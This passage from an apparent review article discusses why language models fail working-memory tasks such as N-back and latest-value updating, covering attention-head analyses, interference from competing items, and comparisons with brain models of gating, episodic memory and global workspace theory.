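On the English problems alone, masking the retrieval-transition heads reduced Llama's accuracy from 73.2% to 3.6%. Nothing in these problems needed translating, so the heads must do more than their name suggests. Patel and colleagues also examined Qwen's answers to questions from a German knowledge and reasoning test that it got wrong under both kinds of masking. With the retrieval-transition heads masked, 64% of these answers were incoherent, for instance because the model repeated itself endlessly, compared with 13% with the retrieval heads masked. If the retrieval-transition heads only selected items, masking them should mostly have produced fluent answers with the wrong content, like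 the Golden Gate Bridge answer in the needle test.

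## Why do language models fail working-memory tasks when the items are still in view?

A language model can give the wrong item even though the right one is still in its context. Models make many errors on the N-back task and on updating tasks, in which they report the latest of several values. The evidence suggests that these errors come from trouble selecting and using the right item, and only some of them look like the failure of a gate.

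### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person or model compares each letter with the one N positions earlier, as in this example for N = 2.

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | none | no match |
| 2 | T | none | no match |
| 3 | M | R | no match |
| 4 | R | T | no match |
| 5 | M | M | match |

The fourth letter is a lure because R appeared recently, but three positions back instead of two. In a 3-back task, the fourth letter would be a match and the fifth would be a lure. A different item becomes "the letter N back" at every step, whereas a register keeps its symbol until a new one replaces it.

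Accuracy is a poor measure here. In a common version of the task, 8 of the 24 letters in a sequence are matches, so always answering "no match" would be right 67% of the time. Researchers therefore use the sensitivity measure $d'$. If $H$ is the share of matches that get the answer "match" (hits) and $F$ is the share of non-matches that get it (false alarms), then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, $d'$ is about 2. If the two rates are equal, it is 0, however often the model answers "match".

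*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) applied the task to language models and suggested that it could serve as an index of their intelligence. Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence with the correct answers to all earlier letters filled in. The models' median $d'$ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Even the largest model's $d'$ fell from 4.28 at N = 1 to 1.15 at N = 6.

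At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures that were one position off, compared with 4% of other non-matches. In the 14 models with published hit rates, the median was about 88%. The models were therefore good at detecting that a letter had appeared recently but poor at determining whether it had appeared in the right position.

### Imprecise attention or interference?

One explanation is that attention cannot focus sharply enough on the target, the letter N positions back. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained transformers with one layer and one head on the task. During training, the attention at each position gradually gathered on the letter N back, and accuracy rose with it. To measure how widely attention was still spread, they added up the entropy of the attention weights:

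$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is 0 if every position attends to a single letter, and it increases as attention spreads. The models trained on larger N had higher entropy and lower accuracy. Gong and Zhang concluded that spread-out attention may cause the capacity limit. They warned against comparing such simple models directly with pretrained ones. Most of their versions with more layers or heads stayed above 95% accuracy.

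In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem arises at readout, because a model represents several items in an entangled form and has to suppress the irrelevant ones to retrieve the target. They found that errors were biased toward recent items and that suppressing information about the stimuli improved performance. Models that did better on working-memory tasks also tended to do better on standard benchmarks.

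Both explanations have roots in research on people. According to Engle's executive attention theory, working memory is limited by the scarce attention people need to keep information accessible despite interference, rather than by storage. Gong and Zhang took their hypothesis from this theory. Interference theories, such as one that Oberauer and colleagues published in 2012, instead emphasise that the items remain available but compete when a person needs one of them.

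Similarly, theories of how people understand sentences propose that cues retrieve the item in memory with the most similar features. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) likens a head's query to the cues and its keys to the features of the items. But it points out that GPT-2 small could make 144 retrievals at each word, one per head, whereas retrieval in people is thought to take effort and be imperfect. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* argues that even a system with perfect storage could face strong limits, because items can interfere with one another while the system manipulates them.

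### Where attention goes on errors

Gong tested the two explanations on the trials that models got wrong. If attention is too imprecise, it should miss the relevant item on those trials. If interference causes the errors, attention should be on the relevant item, and the error should arise afterwards.

Gong looked for the heads that mattered by patching one head at a time between sequences that differed only in the target letter. At N = 2, the most important head alone recovered 16% to 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model. Gong then measured the attention of the top five heads and counted it as on target if the target's line received at least as much as the line before or after it.

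| Type of trial | Attention on target (median) |
|---|---|
| Match, correct answer | 88–91% |
| Match, wrong answer (a miss) | 84% at N = 2, 93% at N = 3, 92% at N = 4 |
| Non-match, correct answer | about 25% |
| Lure, wrong answer (a false alarm) | 4–9% |

Attention was off target on only 16%, 7% and 8% of the misses at N = 2, 3 and 4. To find out where the misses arose, Gong trained a classifier to read the answer from the heads' outputs. On 41% to 57% of misses, attention was on target but the classifier read "no match" from the outputs. On another 27% to 43%, it read the right answer, which later layers then lost.

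Attention differs on lure errors because these heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter. That copy is at the target on a match trial and at the lure on a lure trial. The low attention to the target on ordinary non-matches supports this explanation, since a head that counted N positions back would attend to the target there too. So the heads' success on misses shows only that they can find a repeated letter, which on those trials happens to be at the target, and not that they can find a position.

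The models do compute the distance internally. Gong trained linear probes to distinguish matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen match would rank above a randomly chosen lure, so 0.5 is chance. The probes reached a median of 1.00 at N = 2 and 0.98 at N = 3, while the models' output preference for "match" reached only 0.63 and 0.58. When a model wrongly answered "match" to a lure, the probe still classified the trial as a lure 95% of the time at N = 2 and 86% at N = 3.

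Lure errors therefore resemble a weak output gate. The readout selects by item when it should select by role, and role information has too little influence on the answer. Most misses do not fit this description, because attention reaches the right item but the model fails to use it. An input gate has little to filter out in this task, since every letter may be needed later.

### Blurring the other letters

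Gong next blurred the models' representations of the other letters. He estimated the directions in the residual stream that distinguish the task's 20 letters, then halved the activity along those directions in every layer, for every earlier line except the target's. For comparison, he sharpened the attention of the three most important heads by dividing their scores by a number below one before the softmax.

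| Intervention | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the other letters' content | +0.60 |
| Remove all of the other letters' content | +0.46 |
| Remove random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's content | −1.54 |
| Replace the output of the top ten heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Replace the output of ten random heads with its average | 0.00 |

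Blurring the other letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At N = 2 and 3, it lowered the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed (81% to 83%). Calculated from these medians, $d'$ rises from about 1.6 to 2.3. Gong also tried a version of Xiong and colleagues' method, which removes a single direction, and gained only 0.11.

A simple model explains why blurring could help more than sharpening. Let $S$ be the difference that the target makes to the decision, and let $\beta$ be the difference that the other letters make. Lures push non-matches toward "match", which makes $\beta$ negative. If $\sigma_D$ is the spread caused by the other letters, $\sigma_z$ the spread from everything else, and $a$ the fraction of the other letters' content removed, then

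$$d'(a) = \frac{S + (1-a)\,\beta}{\sqrt{(1-a)^2\,\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

With the invented values $S = 3$, $\beta = -1$ and $\sigma_D = \sigma_z = 1$, removing half of the content raises $d'$ from 1.41 to 2.24. Many heads in many layers can add unwanted letters to the decision, and sharpening three heads affects only what those three contribute. The formula predicts that removing everything should help more than removing half, but it helped less. Gong has no explanation for this.

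The experiment is good evidence that competing letters cause errors, but it doesn't separate the two accounts as cleanly as it appears to. The intervention depends on knowing which letter is the target, so sparing that letter gives the models the information they fail to use. In effect, Gong closed a gate on every item except the target. The intervention also changes the residual stream in every layer, which alters both the keys and the values, so a blurred lure is harder to find and does less harm once found. Sharpening could hardly prevent lure errors, because a head that searches for a repeated letter would only focus more tightly on the lure.

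### Why models trained on the task do better

Attention can still be the bottleneck in some models, even though sharpening it gave only a small gain. A one-layer model has to detect a match through its attention weights, and its $d'$ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. Replacing the softmax with a function that doesn't make positions compete for weight made this decline less steep. Imprecise attention only partly explains the failures of these one-layer models, however. Those that separated neighbouring positions more clearly did not make fewer lure errors, and sharpening their attention made them worse at N = 1 to 5.

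Gong's two-layer models, which can copy the earlier letter before comparing it, did not get worse as N increased. One of them, trained on every N with a cue indicating which N applied, had a $d'$ of 7.7 to 7.8 at every N. The copying step needs a position code that can single out a particular distance. Models with no position code, or with one that only favours nearer positions, failed at every N.

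Xiong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to solve working-memory tasks perfectly. The pretrained models that Gong tested have between 6 and 48 layers, so they are deep enough, and their failure must come from their training. One plausible reason is that noticing a repeated word often helps a model predict ordinary text, while counting back a fixed number of words seldom does. In the Pythia models, performance at N = 2 rose from chance to near its final level between training steps 1,000 and 8,000.

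Other architectures can show a similar decline. An LSTM with a state of 512 numbers solved the task at every N. With 32 numbers, its $d'$ fell from 8.2 to 1.8, as expected when storage is scarce. A selective state-space model, whose gates depend on the input, fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512 numbers.

### Larger models spread the work over more heads

Replacing the ten most important heads with their average lowered $d'$ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models, but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. The drop tended to be smaller in larger models (a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and the change in $d'$). Gong concludes that larger models distribute the task over more heads. Part of the trend may simply reflect that ten heads are a larger share of a small model. In Pythia-70m, removing ten random heads also lowered $d'$ by more than 1.

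The attention results are also weakest for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its top heads were off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3, compared with medians of 16% and 7%. Either imprecise attention is a bigger problem in this model, or its lookup depends on heads outside the top five. Blurring the other letters still raised its $d'$ from 1.60 to 3.38 at N = 3.

This makes it risky to call one head the gate in a larger model. Qwen2.5-14B kept roughly 80% to 90% of its sensitivity without its ten most important heads, and backup heads may have partly compensated for the loss. A test of gating would have to change the queries or keys of many heads together, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with 79 filter heads. If the answer then changes as a gate would change it, the model has a gating function, even if no single head performs it.

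### Did the models understand the task?

A model might also fail because it is doing a different task from the one it was given. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) had eight models name the letter N steps back before judging whether it matched the current letter, and measured how often they named the right one.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
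|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen 1.5 14B consistently did the 1-back task regardless of the instructions. Even after a full demonstration of 2-back, it gave the 1-back answers a higher probability. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted toward 1-back halfway through a sequence. The drift grew stronger when Hu and Lewis filled in 1-back answers for the first part of a sequence, so the model's earlier mistakes probably led to later ones. A person who made such systematic errors would seem to have misunderstood the instructions.

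Llama 3.1 70B kept to the right task for much longer. It named the right letter 75% of the time at 8-back and 57% at 10-back, and practice on the easier versions raised these figures to 80% and 72%. Its accuracy still declined, but the decline began much later than in Gong's models. Model size and task format may each explain part of the difference. Naming the earlier letter separates finding it from comparing it with the current one, and Hu and Lewis report that a model that named the right letter almost always judged it correctly.

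Gong took two precautions against this objection. The prompts showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so a model's own errors could not affect its later answers. He also checked which N-back rule best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule was the wrong one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or higher. The performance of Qwen2.5 models declined similarly in a chat format with one letter per turn.

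These checks make it unlikely that most of the models were doing 1-back. They don't exclude a vaguer wrong rule, such as "answer 'match' if the letter appeared recently". A model following this rule would accept most lures, as these models did, and the correct N could still fit its answers better than any other N. The probes show that the information needed for the right task was present, but not that the model had identified that task.

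### Keeping track of the latest value

In the N-back task, each letter is new information, but when a value changes, the model also has to stop using the old one. If a patient's blood pressure appears as 120, then 128, then 125, the model should give 125 as the latest value. Earlier information can disrupt memory for later information, which psychologists call proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform", and then asked for the latest value of each.

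Accuracy $A$ fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates $n$:

$$A(n) \approx A_0 - b \log n$$

Accuracy therefore fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled, until many models came close to zero. At first, the models' wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category. With more updates, some models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Longer texts alone could not explain the failures, because accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and asked about more categories. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories but scored below 5% with all 46.

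People also suffer from this interference, but their recall tends to level off as more updates accumulate. Oberauer and Vockenberg, whom Wang and Sun cite, attribute this to people unbinding old values before they store new ones. Wang and Sun infer that language models lack such a mechanism. To test whether an instruction could replace it, they told models partway through the stream to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 updates, the instruction changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the errors clustered around the values just before it.

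Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a question about the values so far, a made-up answer, and a message announcing a new set of updates. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45. Misunderstanding the task probably does not explain the failures, because models could correctly state that the answer was at the end of the stream and still give the wrong one.

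Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of stream to compare memory for the first value with memory for the latest. Their main analysis covers 39 models. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300, while accuracy for the first value fell from 94% to 25%. They summarised each model by the area under its accuracy curve:

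$$\text{score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\; d\log_{10}(N+1)$$

Here $N$ is the number of values per category, and a perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher for the first value than for the latest. GPT-5 scored 186 for the first and 99 for the latest. Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly balanced, at 178 and 170, so using attention does not inevitably cause the imbalance. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, with new information disrupting old information more than old disrupts new.

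Some of the lowest scores may not reflect interference. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186 for the first value but only 22 for the latest. If the area comes from straight lines between the tested points, a model that is perfect with three values and gets everything wrong from ten onwards would score

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times \left(\log_{10} 11 - \log_{10} 4\right) \approx 22.0$$

o4-mini has exactly the same score. These models recall the first value so well that such a sudden collapse could come from missing or unusable answers. Across all the models, 42.5% of the errors on the latest value were failures to produce any value, and 56.1% were other values from the right category.

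The results of the two studies also differ on model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted this interference better. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in scores for the first value but only a statistically insignificant 6% for the latest. They suggest that their sample obscured the relationship because it contained more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of the sizes are also estimates. The newest models in either study date from 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

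### Is a gate missing?

Wang and Sun interpret the success of their reset as evidence that a gating mechanism would reduce interference. But the reset cannot have worked like the input gate in the Brown group's small model, where Store or Ignore shapes a symbol's key. The reset and the instruction to forget both come after most of the old values, whose keys are by then fixed. The failure of the instruction is therefore little evidence either way on whether language models have an input gate. The reset must have worked through later tokens, either by giving the new values more distinctive keys or by changing what the final query matches.

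At least three problems could produce the same errors:

- **Storage:** The keys of new values don't set them apart from old values of the same category. This would be a failure of input gating.
- **Readout:** The keys do differ, but the query fails to favour the latest value. This would be a weak output gate.
- **Use:** Attention reaches the latest value, but the old ones still influence the answer, as other letters seem to on many N-back misses. Neither gate would be at fault.

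Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain too much influence because every later token can attend to them, but they call this a post hoc explanation and did not test it inside the models. Nobody seems to have published a head-by-head analysis of outdated values. Researchers could start by checking where attention goes when a model gives an outdated value. If it goes to that value, they could replace the value's keys with keys from a run in which it belonged to another category, leaving its contents unchanged. If the model then gives the latest value, competition between the keys caused the error. Patching the query instead would show whether a better readout could also have fixed it.

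*Learning to Forget* (2026) proposes SleepGate, a design that adds three modules over the key-value cache to handle outdated entries in Wang and Sun's task. The modules would let a model operate on an old entry after a newer one has arrived, an ability that language models may lack.

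## How close is the likeness to the brain?

A language model cannot erase an outdated value, whereas in PBWM a new item replaces the old one in its stripe. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that transformers and brains work very differently, and they base their argument for a likeness on when gates appear and what they are useful for.

### The case for the likeness

If working memory is hard to manage rather than short of space, a system with free storage should face the same difficulty and arrive at a similar solution. From this, Soni and colleagues derived three predictions, and they report that their results support all of them:

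- Gates should form only when a task requires storage and retrieval by role. In the split-set controls, one or both gates failed to appear, and these are the conditions in which gated brain models lose most of their advantage over other networks.
- Gates should help with unfamiliar input. Models that had learned them coped better with new pairings of symbol and register.
- Managing more items should be harder even when storage is free, and experience with gates should help. A third register lowered accuracy, and models that had first learned gates with two registers adapted fastest.

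Many of the small transformers also improved abruptly during training, as people in Frank and Badre's 2012 work did when they discovered a gating policy for nested rules.

Some of this likeness is due to the task, since any system that answers every question correctly has to treat Store and Ignore differently. The more informative result is that changing only the keys or only the queries has the effect of changing one gate.

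The models may differ from people in which gate is harder to learn. After training on three registers, their patching scores were generally lower for input gating than for output gating, whereas Soni and colleagues cite evidence that people find output gating harder to learn. However, a low patching score doesn't necessarily mean that a gate is hard to learn.

### Where the mechanisms differ

A brain gate acts when an item arrives. If the gate stays closed, the item fades, and nothing in PBWM can bring it back. But a transformer's cache keeps ignored items too. Each head computes its own keys, so one head may easily find an item that is hard for another to find.

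No query patch made the small model's second-layer heads attend to an ignored symbol, but the architecture leaves the symbol available. To show this, researchers could freeze the trained model, add one new second-layer head, and train only that head to report the last ignored symbol. The new head should be able to learn this because the first layer has already gathered each trial in one place. A PBWM network with closed input gates could not learn to report the symbol, no matter how long its readout was trained.

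Overwriting differs for a related reason. When C replaces A in Reg0, a fully open PBWM gate erases A, whereas a transformer keeps A but gives it less weight. Unlike PBWM, the transformer can therefore fall back on A if something later hides C, as the small model did when the Brown group patched its keys.

The two systems also maintain items differently. Neurons in a stripe have to keep firing, while cached vectors need no upkeep. The difference in learning may matter more for the argument about capacity. PBWM learns from a dopamine signal, a single number that arrives at all the gates and does not identify which of them deserves the credit. A transformer learns by gradient descent, which calculates how each weight affected the error. For one head, let $L$ be the error, $y$ the head's output and $u = \partial L/\partial y$ the direction in which a change in that output would increase the error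 fastest. The gradient for the score of item $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\, u \cdot (v_j - y)$$

If moving the output toward $v_j$ would reduce the error, this quantity is negative and training raises the item's score. Every item therefore gets its own correction. Soni and colleagues attribute the trouble with a third register to credit assignment, as in the brain models, but these separate corrections mean the problem can't take quite the same form in a transformer. It could instead come from the factor $\alpha_j$, which makes an item's correction close to zero when the item receives almost no attention, so the model learns slowly about items it is not yet attending to.

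Transformers also need far more training than the brain does. The small model was trained on 6 million sequences, counting repeats, which amounts to 60 million same-or-different judgements. Soni and colleagues call the amount of training data transformers need disproportionately large.

### Which properties of gating do the models have?

The six properties set out earlier for judging a likeness concern what gates accomplish, so a transformer can have them despite these differences.

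| Property | Small model | Trained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Selective storage | Yes in effect, though ignored symbols stay in the cache | Untested with similar items to store and ignore |
| Storage by role | Yes, including new pairings; entirely new symbols untested | Yes in short lists, less precisely in long ones |
| Selective readout | Yes | Yes in simple lookups, but often not among similar items |
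| Separability of the two gates | Largely, for keys and queries; untested for single heads | Queries and keys have separate effects in filter heads, but nobody has shown two gates |
| Protection of stored items | Yes in ten-trial sequences; longer ones untested | The entries stay intact, but other items can make them hard to use |
| Learning from task demands | Yes, with some doubt about the scoring of the controls | Untested |

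Two of these verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the property. Selective storage requires that irrelevant items have no effect on later decisions, and the small model achieves this. If it required that the items be absent, no transformer with an ordinary cache could pass. Nothing alters a cached entry, so every transformer passes a literal test of protection, even one that can no longer retrieve the entry it needs. A fairer test is whether the model can retrieve that entry, and language models often fail it because of interference at readout.

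Filling the gap in the last row would require new training runs. Researchers could train two copies of a language model on text that differs only in whether instructions to ignore something matter later, then compare how patching the keys affects each copy.

### Attention as episodic memory

A rival view compares attention with episodic memory, which is memory for particular events. It focuses on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming such memories. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the transformer's function as close to that of the hippocampus, but stresses that the analogy is not anatomical.

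In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) propose that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores values. They liken the keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a passage but doesn't contain it. Separating the two allows keys that are easy to tell apart and values that are faithful to the content. In a small simulation, training moved the keys for two classes of item into opposite quadrants of a plane, while the values came to match what the model had to recall.

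On this view, people forget mainly because they cannot find a memory, not because it is gone. In experiments by Shiffrin, people studied several lists of words and then tried to recall the list before the latest one. Their success depended on the length of the list they were trying to recall but not on the length of the latest list, which should have mattered if new words had pushed out old ones. Berens and colleagues asked people to recall the locations that went with certain words. As time passed, people recalled fewer locations, but those they did recall were as precise as before. People can also judge whether they know an answer before they can produce it, which makes sense if a query can match a key without retrieving the value.

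The cache of a transformer fits this account better than it fits a stripe. It keeps every item, and its failures in updating tasks look like failures to select among items that are still there. But a key-value memory can have a gate at storage too. Gershman and colleagues describe a learning rule by Tyulmankov and colleagues which, slightly simplified, changes the key $K_i$ and value $V_i$ in slot $i$ by

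$$\Delta K_i \propto \mu\,\gamma_i\,(x - K_i), \qquad \Delta V_i \propto \mu\,\gamma_i\,\alpha_i\,(v - V_i)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $v$ the content to store and $\alpha_i$ the activity of slot $i$. The signal $\mu$ is 0 or 1 for the whole memory and works like an input gate. In the brain, dopamine or acetylcholine might carry it. When $\mu$ is 0, nothing enters. When it is 1, the new item goes into the slot for which $\gamma_i = 1$, which is the one the network has left unused for longest. The rule controls whether an item is stored but doesn't use the item's role to choose a slot, so in a memory with few slots, a new symbol for Reg0 could overwrite the symbol for Reg1.

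Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, made the connection mathematically. They began with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that learns to predict what it will see next as it moves around. To recall what is at a location, it compares the code $g_t$ for that location with the codes of all the places it has visited, and weights the sights $x_\tau$ accordingly. With some constant factors left out, this is

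$$\hat{x}_t \propto \sum_{\tau < t} (g_t \cdot g_\tau)\, x_\tau$$

The formula is attention without the softmax. Whittington and colleagues then trained a transformer whose position codes changed with each movement. Some of its units became active at places that formed a regular grid, like the grid cells recorded in rodents. Others resembled place cells, which respond to particular locations. The researchers argue that transformers are close to the brain's memory system because the equations match those of an existing hippocampal model, not because of this resemblance.

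This transformer stores items by role, if the location counts as the role and the sight as the item. But it uses the same projection for queries and keys, and the comparison with input and output gates depends on keeping them separate. It also has no instruction to ignore anything.

Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, used human behaviour instead. When people study a list of words and recall them in any order, one word tends to bring back others from nearby in the list, more often those that followed it than those that came before. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a context vector $c_i$ that drifts as each word arrives:

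$$c_i = \rho\, c_{i-1} + \beta\, c_i^{\text{in}}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the context change faster, and $\rho$ keeps the vector's length constant. Words that appeared close together have similar contexts, so retrieving one makes the others easier to retrieve.

Li and colleagues showed that CMR resembles a two-layer attention circuit with an induction head, then fitted CMR to the attention scores of heads in 12 language models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. In most of the models they tested, ablating the 10% of heads most similar to CMR reduced the benefit of a longer context more than ablating random heads did. They caution that other properties of these heads could explain the effect, and that CMR may not describe the mechanism in larger models.

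A memory that relies on closeness in time would do badly on the reference-back-2 task, because the symbols near the correct one may belong to the other register or come from Ignore trials. An attention head has to skip those symbols.

### Current state or full history?

Soni and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the episodic view. Episodic memory has a high capacity but is vulnerable to interference from earlier events. Working memory, they argue, has to update its contents "in a Markovian fashion", which means that the new contents depend only on the current contents and the latest input:

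$$m_t = F(m_{t-1}, \text{input}_t)$$

Only the symbol that a register currently holds matters, not the ones it held before. The researchers take the absence of gates in the simpler tasks to show that managing this state requires more than ordinary key-value retrieval. They don't reject the comparison with episodic memory, and suggest that attention could support several forms of memory, depending on what a model learns to do.

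The reply is right about what the task demands, but the small model meets that demand episodically. Suppose one sequence stores A and then C in Reg0, and another stores B and then C. A PBWM network with fully open gates reaches the same state both times. A transformer has a different cache in each case and works out the current symbol from the history whenever a question comes. Its errors might therefore differ between the two sequences, even though its correct answers are the same. If it sometimes retrieves replaced symbols, it should wrongly accept A more often after the first sequence than after the second. The 15 imperfect models that the Brown group trained would suit this test.

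### Cognitive maps and a global workspace

Research from 2026 draws two broader parallels with the brain. Qin and colleagues looked for cognitive maps, internal representations of how things relate to one another. They gave 11 language models contexts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at "Eve" from a context about another family. The models that could do the task then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, without carrying over her relatives from the other family.

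The activity at a name was approximately the sum of a name vector and a role vector. Exchanging two people's role vectors, as Feng and Steinhardt did with their tags, swapped the people's roles.

Qin and colleagues also found that some key-value pairs link a name to a role and others link a role to a name. By changing only the values that led back to Alice's name, they made a model answer that Beth's mother was Daisy, although it still named Beth as Alice's daughter. In the gate equation, a stripe holds only one item for its role, so there is no second copy that could conflict with it. The study supports storage by role in language models, but it doesn't test input gating because every statement in its contexts was relevant. The researchers discuss a parallel with the hippocampus but don't compare the models with brain data.

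The other parallel is with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to many specialised processes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for something similar in its Claude models. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream's effect on later outputs over a thousand prompts to find directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" along these directions, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish.

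In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, point out that a model tracks the number of characters in a line automatically, but that this number enters the workspace only when the task requires it. Of the workspace results, this comes closest to input gating, because the task determines what becomes available for flexible use. The finding doesn't show whether keys control entry or whether the model can find items by role.

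Capacity is harder to compare. The workspace held about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. But many of those concepts were related, and a later analysis found only about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache also note that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, which a transformer largely lacks, though successive layers and generated tokens may partly make up for this.

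### Same behaviour, function or mechanism?

Some of these comparisons support stronger claims than others. To show that a model and a person behave alike, researchers need to find the same pattern of successes, errors and learning in both on the same task. The effects of task demands and of a third register are a start. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank found that people slow down when a gate has to switch, but a transformer has no comparable response time because it does the same sequence of computations at every token. Researchers could instead measure the gap between its logits for "same" and "different". The model that the Brown group analysed makes no errors on its test set, so the imperfect models would again be more useful.

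Claiming that the transformer and the brain share a function requires evidence from interventions in both. Patching the keys and queries provides this evidence for the small model, at least for two heads together. In people, brain damage offers some causal evidence for an input gate, but the evidence for an output gate is mostly correlational. The functional likeness is therefore less certain for output gating, even though the transformer results for the queries are clear.

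Two systems share a mechanism only if they have corresponding parts that go through corresponding steps. The small model has no brake to release, no loop that keeps an item active and no overwriting, so it doesn't share PBWM's mechanism. The brain might still use something like key-query matching. To help test this, researchers could try to decode A from prefrontal activity after C has replaced it in a person's memory, or try to bring A back with a magnetic pulse. PBWM predicts that no trace of A remains in the stripe that held it, while a cache-like store would keep one. A trace in the hippocampus would be less conclusive, because the brain could have both kinds of memory.

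Soni and colleagues did not compare their models with neural recordings. Whittington and colleagues compare their model's units with published recordings from animals, and they cite work in which transformers predict activity in the brain's language areas, but neither comparison concerns gating. The EEG signals that Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank recorded during the reference-back-2 task would allow a more relevant test. Some of the Brown group's 20 repeat models were accurate but had low gating scores. If models with clear gates predicted the EEG signals better than those models did, the likeness would extend beyond what the task requires.
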